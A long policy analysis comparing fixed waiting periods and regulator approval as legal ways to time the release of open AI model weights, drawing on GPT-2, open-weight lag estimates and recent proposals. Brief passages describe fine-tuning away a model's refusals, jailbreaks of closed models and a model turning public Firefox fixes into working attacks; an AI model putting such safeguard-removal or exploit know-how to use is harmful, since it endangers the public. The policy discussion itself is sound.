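# Fixed delays or regulator approval: two ways for the law to time the release of AI model weights

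## What it means to put a legal timetable on releasing model weights

Staged release means widening access to an AI model step by step, for example from a few chosen partners to a paid online service and then to files that anyone can download. The developers who have done this did so by choice. A law that made it compulsory would have to say when the last step may happen, and the two basic options are a fixed waiting period and a regulator's approval. The choice matters more for the last step than for the earlier ones, because a developer cannot take the files back after publishing them.

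### What weights are, and why nobody can recall them

The files hold the model's weights, which are the numbers a language model uses in the long series of calculations that turns a question into an answer. To train the model, the developer shows it an enormous number of examples, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Anyone with the weights, some standard software and enough computing power can run the model.

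Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into a web page or an app, or their own software sends text to the developer's computers through an API (application programming interface) and gets an answer back. Because the weights stay with the developer, it can watch for misuse, close an account, tighten a filter overnight or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control, because users download the weights and run the model on their own or rented machines. But open weights also let a hospital use the model without sending patient records to an outside company, and let a small firm adapt it to a language that the developer neglected.

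In the *Background* chapter of its July 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out that a hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete a model's files, but people who already have them can keep sharing them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent instead of a hosting site. BitTorrent is a file-sharing protocol designed to keep any one party from controlling it, so there was no central server to shut down.

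Each copy of a model's weights includes the developer's safeguards, but these can be removed. A developer typically trains a model to refuse certain requests, and that behaviour is stored in the weights. Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of new examples) can remove it, and takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. One person can remove the refusals and share the altered version with everybody else. Users also find wordings that get round the refusals of closed models, known as jailbreaks, but the developer of a closed model can block these once they are discovered.

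"Irreversible" is slightly too strong a word for releases of the very largest models. These models need hardware of the kind found in commercial data centers, and NTIA noted that large or heavily used models are more likely to run there, where legal measures such as takedown requests can be used. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise holds that developers lose control at publication but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. So governments can obstruct some uses of a published model, but they cannot get the files back, and the obstruction weakens as computing gets cheaper.

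A regulator who holds a model back for too long can therefore allow its release the following week, although the time developers and users have lost may be considerable. Releasing a model too early can't be undone. NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter concludes that restrictions work best before a capability has appeared in any open-weight model, since afterwards it may be impossible to remove. This justifies some wait but doesn't determine how long it should be, and the argument loses most of its force once another developer has published a model that can do the same things.

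NTIA observed that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the findings that would justify keeping a model's weights back may arrive only after its release. Staged release is meant to address this by letting people use the model first in a form that the developer can still withdraw, so that what they discover can inform the decision about the weights.

### GPT-2, and what happened to the term

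The standard example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it wrote fluently enough to worry the company. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes OpenAI's reason for withholding the full model as "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI then published four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest by number of parameters (another word for weights).

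| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A blog post and a paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release process and a model-sharing agreement |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code, a detection model and an updated report |

The last version came out on November 5, judging by the date on The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

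OpenAI used the intervals for research, much of it by outside partners. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10, and the scores were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest version. But a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuned versions could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", however, and released the model.

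In August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the largest model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. OpenAI had therefore set a rough date and kept the right to stop the release. By November, other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give the field a complete test case.

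The GPT-2 case is weak evidence that waiting prevents harm. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and OpenAI conceded that a determined actor could do the same without any release. The nine months were quiet, but they could have been quiet either because the wait worked or because the model was never very dangerous. The case does show that a developer can announce a staged release, learn something at each stage and complete it. OpenAI published weights at every stage, so every stage was irreversible, and it exercised caution by releasing weaker models first.

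The meaning of "staged release" has since become less clear. A blog post titled *Staged release* argues that the term had a definite meaning for GPT-2 (publishing a weaker version, watching what happened, then publishing the full one) but has none for models that people reach only through an interface. For those models, it can mean offering a weaker version first, giving access to a small group of users first, or offering the full model with some functions, such as fine-tuning, switched off. The post also expresses doubt that any of these does much when a new model is only slightly better than its predecessors. A commenter replied that the term does at least imply not releasing weights immediately. A statute that required "staged release" without defining the stages would allow a developer to give ten customers early access one day and post the weights the next.

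### From a voluntary practice to two possible rules

The options in NTIA's *Policy Approaches* chapter include mandating staged release, in which access widens over time as the developer evaluates risks and effects, and having a government agency review and approve model licenses before the weights are released. NTIA weighed the possible gains, such as a higher barrier to building biological weapons and less help for rival states, against the harm to research and transparency and the chance that talent and investment would move to countries with looser rules. It added that if other countries capable of building such models did not also restrict them, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

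NTIA recommended monitoring instead. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It wanted the government to collect evidence on what open and closed models can do, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crosses them, but admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do much of this. The finding is now more than two years old, and the report's example of a newly capable open model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, belongs to a much weaker generation. The report's assessment of the risk is therefore more dated than its reasoning about irreversibility.

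A footnote in the same chapter describes a proposal by Anthony Barrett, who commented on NTIA's inquiry. Developers would first offer a model in some controlled form and publish the weights only if no substantial harm had emerged "over a sufficient time period" and there was "a sufficient level of confidence in risk management". This is sensible advice for a careful company, but a law would need to specify how long is sufficient and whose confidence counts.

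A legislature can build its rule on either half of that proposal:

- **Fixed delay:** the law bars publication of the weights for a set period and then lifts the bar without any further decision.
- **Evidence gate:** the law bars publication of the weights until a regulator finds that the model meets a stated safety standard.

Under either rule, a hold is the bar on releasing one particular model's weights. If nobody examines the model, the hold still ends under a fixed delay, but under an evidence gate it continues unless the law provides otherwise.

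Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently gave a small private demonstration of both ideas. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and describes steps the company has already taken. One step is a fixed delay: for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The restriction ends on day 15 regardless of what the company has learned by then. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei regards the delay as an experiment and a small first step toward a speed limit.

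Anthropic's other step was to pause the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that catch dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the filters did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. This pause has no end date. It ends when Anthropic, rather than a regulator, decides the filters are good enough.

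Critics objected to the length of the wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of models would come before a loss of control and calculated that 14 days for each would add 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was kinder and called the effect "non-negligible". Modeling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if Anthropic applied it throughout the period of fastest progress.

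Amodei wants legislation to set a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. This already combines the two approaches, since a delay that an official can keep extending works much like a requirement for approval. Amodei would also let the government use a defined administrative process to block releases that pose an unacceptable risk.

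Both of Anthropic's current waits are voluntary, and neither concerns published weights. The 14-day wait restricts what Anthropic does with a model inside the company, and the pause restricts sales of access to models whose weights Anthropic keeps. Anthropic can reverse either one if it proves mistaken, whereas a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

### The law in December 2026

In the United States, a June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for voluntary government review before release, with a 30-day window. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing models, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary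 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The European Union has more power. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with an exemption for technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

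None of the three makes a date or a regulator's approval a general condition for publishing weights. No other jurisdiction is known to do so, though this is less certain. Some measures come close. China's simplified license would still be a license, so the final rules could amount to a light evidence gate for the technologies on the list. In the United States, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June to obtain export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls this the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. The report comes from a small news site and deserves some caution. Even if it is accurate, the requirement governs exports by one company that does not publish its weights. The federal government may gain a broader power. *Senate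 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let it stop the release of models it considers unsafe and would also override state AI laws.

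## Fixed delays: how they work and how much protection they buy

A legislature could write a fixed delay in one sentence: no developer may publish a model's weights until 90 days after customers can first pay to use the model. But the drafters have to choose which event starts the clock, how long the wait lasts and what, if anything, stops the clock. They also have to say what the developer may do when the wait ends.

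### The parts of the rule

The starting event can move the date by months. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on March 1, its staff start using the model on March 15, and paying customers get access on June 1. A 90-day delay could then end on any of three dates:

| Event that starts the clock | Date of the event | Weights may come out on |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | March 1 | May 30 |
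| First internal use | March 15 | June 13 |
| First paid access | June 1 | August 30 |

The best time to start the clock is when the developer begins selling access to the model, because that date is public and outside researchers then have something to test. If the clock ran from the end of training, the delay could expire before any customer had tried the model, and nobody outside the company would have learned anything from the wait. The end of training is also hard to date, because developers keep adjusting a model after the main run. Outsiders can't see when staff first use a model, so that date would be hard to check too. Some developers, however, such as university groups, sell nothing. The ban on publishing has to apply before the clock starts, or a developer could avoid it by never selling the model. A group with no customers could therefore never publish unless the law let it start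 the clock another way, for instance by giving independent testers access.

Developers who wait by choice may pick a much shorter period than 90 days. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai launched its model GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai planned to use the time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) puts the release of the weights in August, so the company seems to have kept to its date.

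Stopping the clock makes sense when the wait no longer serves its purpose. If the developer withdraws the model from sale ten days into a 90-day delay, outsiders can't study it, so the remaining 80 days should not run until it returns. The law can list such events in advance, and anyone can check whether one has occurred. But if an official may stop the clock because a model seems worrying, the delay becomes an evidence gate, as Amodei's extendable waiting period could.

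When the period ends, the developer may publish but does not have to. In 2025 Meta put off releasing Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls (AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, 2025). A duty to publish would be much harsher, because it would make companies such as Anthropic give away the product they sell and would stop a developer from holding back a model that its own staff had come to fear. The end of the period also ends only this restriction, so others, such as export controls, would still apply on day 91.

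### The case for waiting

Supporters of a delay need three things to be true:

- Defenders do better if they have time to prepare for a capability before attackers get it.
- Somebody can estimate how much time they need.
- Nobody else will publish an equally capable model before that time is up.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, set out the reasoning behind the first of these in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the price of building the best model keeps rising, but once some model has reached a given level of ability, the price of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may need only a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Keeping everyone from getting a given ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, therefore gets harder every year and takes increasingly intrusive surveillance.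 Toner would rather use the limited time before the ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

She offers her examples as a non-expert's sketches. They include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the broader idea, adaptation, as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It recommends adaptation because controls on development and spread become less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and because such controls block good uses along with bad ones.

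A legal delay gives society months to prepare defenses, but someone has to do that work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, partly because it is easier to justify intervening against AI companies than across society at large. A legislature that passes a delay without funding defensive work may only postpone the same attack.

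### Does openness help defenders or attackers more?

Many companies reject the assumption that releasing weights helps attackers more than defenders. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are among the signatories of a July 24, 2026 open letter making this case, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The signatories concede that nobody can easily trace or reverse modified copies. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks, and that open weights let many independent teams find and fix flaws. They cite open-source software as a precedent. If they are right, a delay keeps useful tools from defenders.

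Amodei replied a few days later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he thinks broad access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders, and his main example is biology. A capable model might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years of practical work in the best case (he cites Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines). He wants mandatory testing before release to settle the question for each sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

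Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories build on open models or sell the chips and cloud services that run them.

Much of the dispute depends on whether defenders need the weights themselves. If paid access is enough, a delay does them little harm, because they can use the model in the meantime. But a power company may be unable to send details of its network to an outside firm, and a closed model's filters may stop it from writing the test attack that a security team needs. These defenders can start serious preparation only when the weights are released, so a delay holds up defence as well as attack. This matters less in biology, since nobody needs a model's weights to build a vaccine factory or stockpile masks.

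In a report of October 29, 2026, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, the research group Epoch AI describes giving GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Even after developers write a fix, users remain exposed until the update arrives, and an attacker with a good open model can use those days to build an attack. A head start would help most here if software makers used it to ship fixes faster.

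### How much exposure a delay removes

Call the legal delay D, the time defenders need T, and the open-weight lag L. The lag is the time until an equally capable model is openly available from somebody else anyway. Count all three in months from the day defenders first get access to the capability. Attackers get open weights when the delay ends or when another developer publishes, whichever comes first, so the defenders' head start is the smaller of D and L. The time for which attackers have the capability and defenders are not ready is then:

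**remaining exposure = max(0, T − min(D, L))**

The "max" only keeps the answer from going below zero when defenders finish early.

If T = 9 and L = 4, a delay of three months leaves 9 − 3 = 6 months of exposure. A delay of six months leaves 5, because an equal model comes out in month four and the rest of the delay adds no protection. A delay of twelve months also leaves 5, so its last eight months make the developer and its users wait without protecting anyone. Lengthening a delay helps only until it reaches L or T, whichever is smaller.

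These terms show how serious Amodei's point about biology is. If defenders need three years and L is still four months, no delay can bring exposure below 32 months. An evidence gate in one country would have the same limit, because a regulator who never grants permission still can't stop a developer abroad from publishing. Better forecasting can still help, and Toner recommends it as a second way to widen the buffer. Toner also notes that AI companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people with biological weapons. If such work gives a year's warning and people act on it, defenders will need 24 more months at first access instead of 36.

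T is the hardest of the three numbers to know. It depends on how much money and effort go into defence, and no field has an agreed figure. Toner herself warns that the buffer may be too short, that operators of critical infrastructure may find change extremely difficult, and that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking.

Uncertainty about L also matters, because using its average gives the wrong answer. Suppose T is nine months and L is equally likely to be two months or eight. If we use the average of five, a six-month delay appears to leave four months of exposure. It actually leaves seven months if L is two and three if L is eight, an average of five. A twelve-month delay leaves seven months or one, an average of four. A delay somewhat longer than the best guess at L can therefore be worthwhile in case the rival is slow.

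The formula counts months but leaves out the drawbacks of a delay. The AI Frontiers essay opposes enforced gaps between closed and open models because they would leave businesses and researchers renting their best tools from a few large firms. Each hold under a fixed delay ends, but new models keep arriving, so the best weights anyone could legally publish would always be D months old. The essay also argues that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that argument is weaker now than it was in August 2025. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began.

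### How far behind are open models?

L, unlike T, is measured, usually by taking an open model's test score and finding the day a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with a general index that puts models from different years on one scale. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. The gap grows daily until the next strong open model appears, and then it drops.

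AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only hacking. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and then had them carry out long attacks on simulated networks alone. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

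| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | October | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on networks |
| CAISI | July | Overall; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Overall | 4 months on average |

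These estimates agree fairly well given how different the tests are, but none is stable enough to write into a statute as a constant. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in cyber for open models released between January and September 2025. The gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, in which case the public tests underestimate L.

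The gap may also be wider for the most dangerous abilities. In July, the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on 41 tasks in which the worst possible outcome is that the attacker can run any code on the target machine. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the tasks, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Some attackers must wait longer because a person with one consumer graphics card cannot run a model the size of Kimi. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card matched the frontier within a year or less.

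Most of these measurements start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka points out that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. D and L must start on the same day for the formula to work, so if a law counts D from the end of training, L must be counted from then too, and it will be longer than the published figures.

On current estimates, most or all of a 60- to 90-day delay, the length Amodei suggested for a different restriction, would be effective. Toner has found that some people who argue for nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two. That is longer than every estimate in the table, and if only one country imposed it, most of the delay would have no effect.

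A delay may provide no protection if the developer already trails its competitors. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, making it the strongest American open model on Raschka's index. But Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher and had already been available for 27 days. By that measure, an American law delaying Ergo's release by 90 days would have given defenders no extra time. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese and argues that an American retreat would only make the risks worse.

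A new delay also can't hold back abilities that are already publicly available. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organizations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets this as a sign that the agencies have given up on keeping powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

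### If Chinese developers publish less

L is short largely because Chinese companies give their weights away, and that could change. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models, up to a ban on public release. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) predicted a system in which companies publish basic models freely, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay in China. The draft export controls followed in October. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) wrote that they could mark a shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open weights.

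The draft would cover the models relevant to this report. Rong Zhihui's Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) lists three thresholds, and a model needs to meet only one: 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten. Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold, but it escapes the controls because the draft exempts technology that is already public. That exemption would not cover a model that its developer has yet to publish.

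Chinese developers have so far kept releasing weights. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a state-affiliated account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had, within a week of the draft, completed the registration needed to release models openly. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply but is making clear that it can.

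If it did, the best remaining open models might well be American. Raschka puts the leading one, Ergo, 177 days behind the closed frontier, or about six months. The table shows the exposure left when defenders need nine months, for lags of four months (the figure used earlier), six months and twelve months.

| Legal delay | L = 4 months | L = 6 months | L = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
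| 6 months | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 months | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A three-month delay gives the same protection in every column, because it is always shorter than L. The twelve-month delay goes from mostly wasted to fully protective as L grows. If China stopped supplying open models, L might well exceed six months, because an American law would hold back American open models as well. Chinese restraint would therefore make a long delay elsewhere more useful, but also harder on users, who would have fewer open models to turn to in the meantime.

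Nobody can forecast L well enough to fix D for a decade. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend in one widely shared chart and forecast that open models would catch up with closed ones on December 3, 2026. Raschka's 93-day figure is for that same day. A legislature could tie the delay to a published estimate of L and update it every year, applying each new figure only to models whose delay had not yet started. A developer would still know the release date for a model's weights from the day of launch.

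### A danger found on day 89

Suppose a hold ends after 90 days, and on day 89 a tester finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Under a pure fixed delay, the developer may still publish on schedule. The law allows release but doesn't require it, so a responsible developer would wait. OpenAI kept the same freedom to wait with GPT-2. But a law also has to deal with developers who would publish anyway.

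One fix is to allow a single extension of set length, say 60 days, only if a named body certifies a danger of a kind listed in the statute. The extension ends automatically, so the rule is still a fixed delay, though its end date is slightly less certain. A legislature could instead leave such cases to a separate emergency power, which would amount to an evidence gate for the few models that need one. Either way, the developer should have to report serious findings as they arise. Otherwise it could learn of the danger on day 40 and not disclose it until day 91.

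Sixty days would make little difference to the world's defences against a pathogen, but it might be enough time to change the model. Ordinary refusal training wouldn't be enough, because anyone with the weights can undo it, but Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make open models safer. If the developer can remove the dangerous ability and keep the rest, it can publish the altered version. If it can't, the extension runs out and the fixed delay gives no further protection.

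### A launch in name only

If the legal delay starts when a developer first sells access to its model, the developer may be tempted to sell as little access as possible. It could sign up ten friendly customers, set a price nobody else would pay, or launch in one small country. Most defenders would then have no access to the model during the delay.

In the earlier example, with T = 9, L = 4 and a six-month delay, defenders should be exposed for five months. But if the developer opens the service to everyone else only after three months, and a rival publishes an equally capable model in month four, most defenders will have had one month to prepare. They will be exposed for eight months, even though the developer has obeyed the law.

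The remedy is to define the starting event by who can use the model. The clock might start only when security researchers, infrastructure operators and independent testers can get access at the ordinary price, and stop whenever the developer withdraws that access. The developer should also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that it can't publish a stronger model than the one it launched. But developers patch their models often, and restarting the clock at every change would punish them for fixing faults. The law could restart it only when a new version scores markedly higher on specified tests of dangerous capability.

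Wide access during the hold also gives rivals more chance to copy the model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Amodei believes that industrial-scale distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. The signatories of the July letter defend distillation as a normal and widely used technique, though they too object to unlawful copying. If Amodei is right, a launch broad enough to let defenders prepare may also shorten L. A developer can watch for customers who send millions of systematic queries, but if it admits every defender, it can't be sure of keeping out everyone who wants to copy the model.

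## Evidence gates: who must prove what, and when a gate beats a clock

A fixed delay treats all models alike, while an evidence gate is meant to allow harmless models to be released and block dangerous ones. How well it does this depends on how the legislature writes the rule and how much anyone can find out about a model before its release.

### The parts of a gate

A law that sets up a gate has to settle five points:

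- the standard that the evidence must meet
- who loses if the evidence is inconclusive (the burden of proof)
- who decides
- what record of evidence the decision rests on
- whether the developer can appeal against a refusal

The law can set a standard for the model's abilities, the strength of its safeguards or only the developer's procedure. If it only requires certain tests, a developer could publish alarming results and still release the weights. The law must also say which models need approval, or even a model that a student trains for homework would need it. NTIA recommended that the federal government set criteria for which models to test before their weights become widely available.

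Developers also need to be able to read the standard. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the White House has no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary reviews, which reportedly exempt American open-weight models. If a mandatory gate also had an unpublished standard, developers would have to guess what evidence to collect.

The burden of proof matters because much of the evidence about a new model will be inconclusive. Testers may find that it helps novices with laboratory work but be unable to say whether the help is enough to produce a weapon. In that case, the weights can be released if the regulator has the burden of proof, but not if the developer does. The essay in AI Frontiers puts the burden on the regulator. Powerful open models would be legal by default, and the government could restrict one only with reasonably confident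 evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. The essay would still accept a duty on developers to get outside evaluations before release, so a law can require developers to supply evidence while leaving the regulator to prove the case.

At present the developer usually decides whether to release a model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that a company could run on itself. It sorts models into a green zone (publish the weights), a yellow zone (release in stages or only to approved users) and a red zone (suspend the release and evaluate again). The paper, written partly by Z.ai staff, gives the company's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got access, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. The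 release also included a two-week wait, so it combined a date with a condition. But Z.ai itself judged whether it had met the condition, and a refusal would have delayed its own product.

The right of appeal depends on the record, because without the reasons for a decision, a developer has no finding to dispute and a court can't review the decision properly. In June, for example, the US government used export controls to force a frontier model off the market. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because officials apparently acted on a jailbreak report from Amazon, with no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger.

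### Approving and blocking

A law weaker than a strict evidence gate would let the developer publish unless the regulator finds a stated fault and blocks the release. Even with the same standard and tests, the two laws can give opposite results when the regulator is short of staff or unsure.

A power to block releases works well enough for closed models, even after launch, as the June episode showed. For open weights, it is nearly useless unless the regulator acts before publication. The law would therefore have to make developers give notice, hand over their evidence and wait out a short fixed delay, perhaps 30 days, at the end of which the regulator could refuse the release.

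A duty to undergo testing is even weaker when the tester can't stop the release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzed a framework centered on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It saw liability for severe harms as the backstop. Liability may deter a rich company, but a start-up that publishes weights could cause far more damage than it could pay for.

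### The Centre for Future Generations: open only what is demonstrably safe

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has proposed something close to a strict gate. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would open a model's weights only when there is "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". The proposal was a response to inconsistent decisions by companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 with few restrictions, though R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that these benchmarks don't measure weapons risk, but nobody outside the two companies could check whether both decisions made sense.

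The proposal has several levels of access. Most models could still be free to download. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only verified researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get medical and genetic data from UK Biobank. Others could use a sandbox, a controlled environment for working with a model without handling its weights. A model too dangerous for any of these "must not be released at all". The proposal acknowledges that progress may eventually make some models too dangerous for any level of access.

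Letting verified researchers download the weights is the riskiest part of this arrangement. The more people who have the files, the more likely someone is to leak them, and one leak amounts to publication. A sandbox avoids this risk but gives researchers less freedom to examine the model's internals.

Özcan and colleagues want the government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, because international standards bodies move too slowly. They suggest building on the safety case, a structured argument that links each precise claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. They also want specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to help write the tests.

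The proposal clearly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but "credible evidence" is a loose standard. The proposal's own example is a pair of 2025 studies of AI and biological weapons, from the US National Academies and the RAND Corporation. Both found that attackers would still need substantial expertise, but the RAND study, which examined general-purpose language models, was much more alarming than the National Academies study, which concentrated on specialized design tools. A regulator could cite one to approve a model and the other to refuse it. A statute based on this proposal would need a more exact test, a named agency to apply it and a route of appeal.

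### Anthropic: block only for listed violations

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) is more detailed about enforcement and much more cautious about giving officials discretion. It would cover developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI R&D. They would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other three. They would publish the results and regularly engage an independent evaluator.

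Anthropic offers a menu of enforcement options. One would let an agency act when it finds any of these violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite their safeguards.

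Under an optional limit that Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If government scientists thought a model was dangerous but the developer and a properly qualified evaluator disagreed, the agency would have no grounds to block it. Another option would require the agency to sue for any remedy, with temporary orders available in emergencies. Developers could challenge remedies through fast-track judicial review. The government therefore bears the burden of proof, though developers have to produce most of the evidence.

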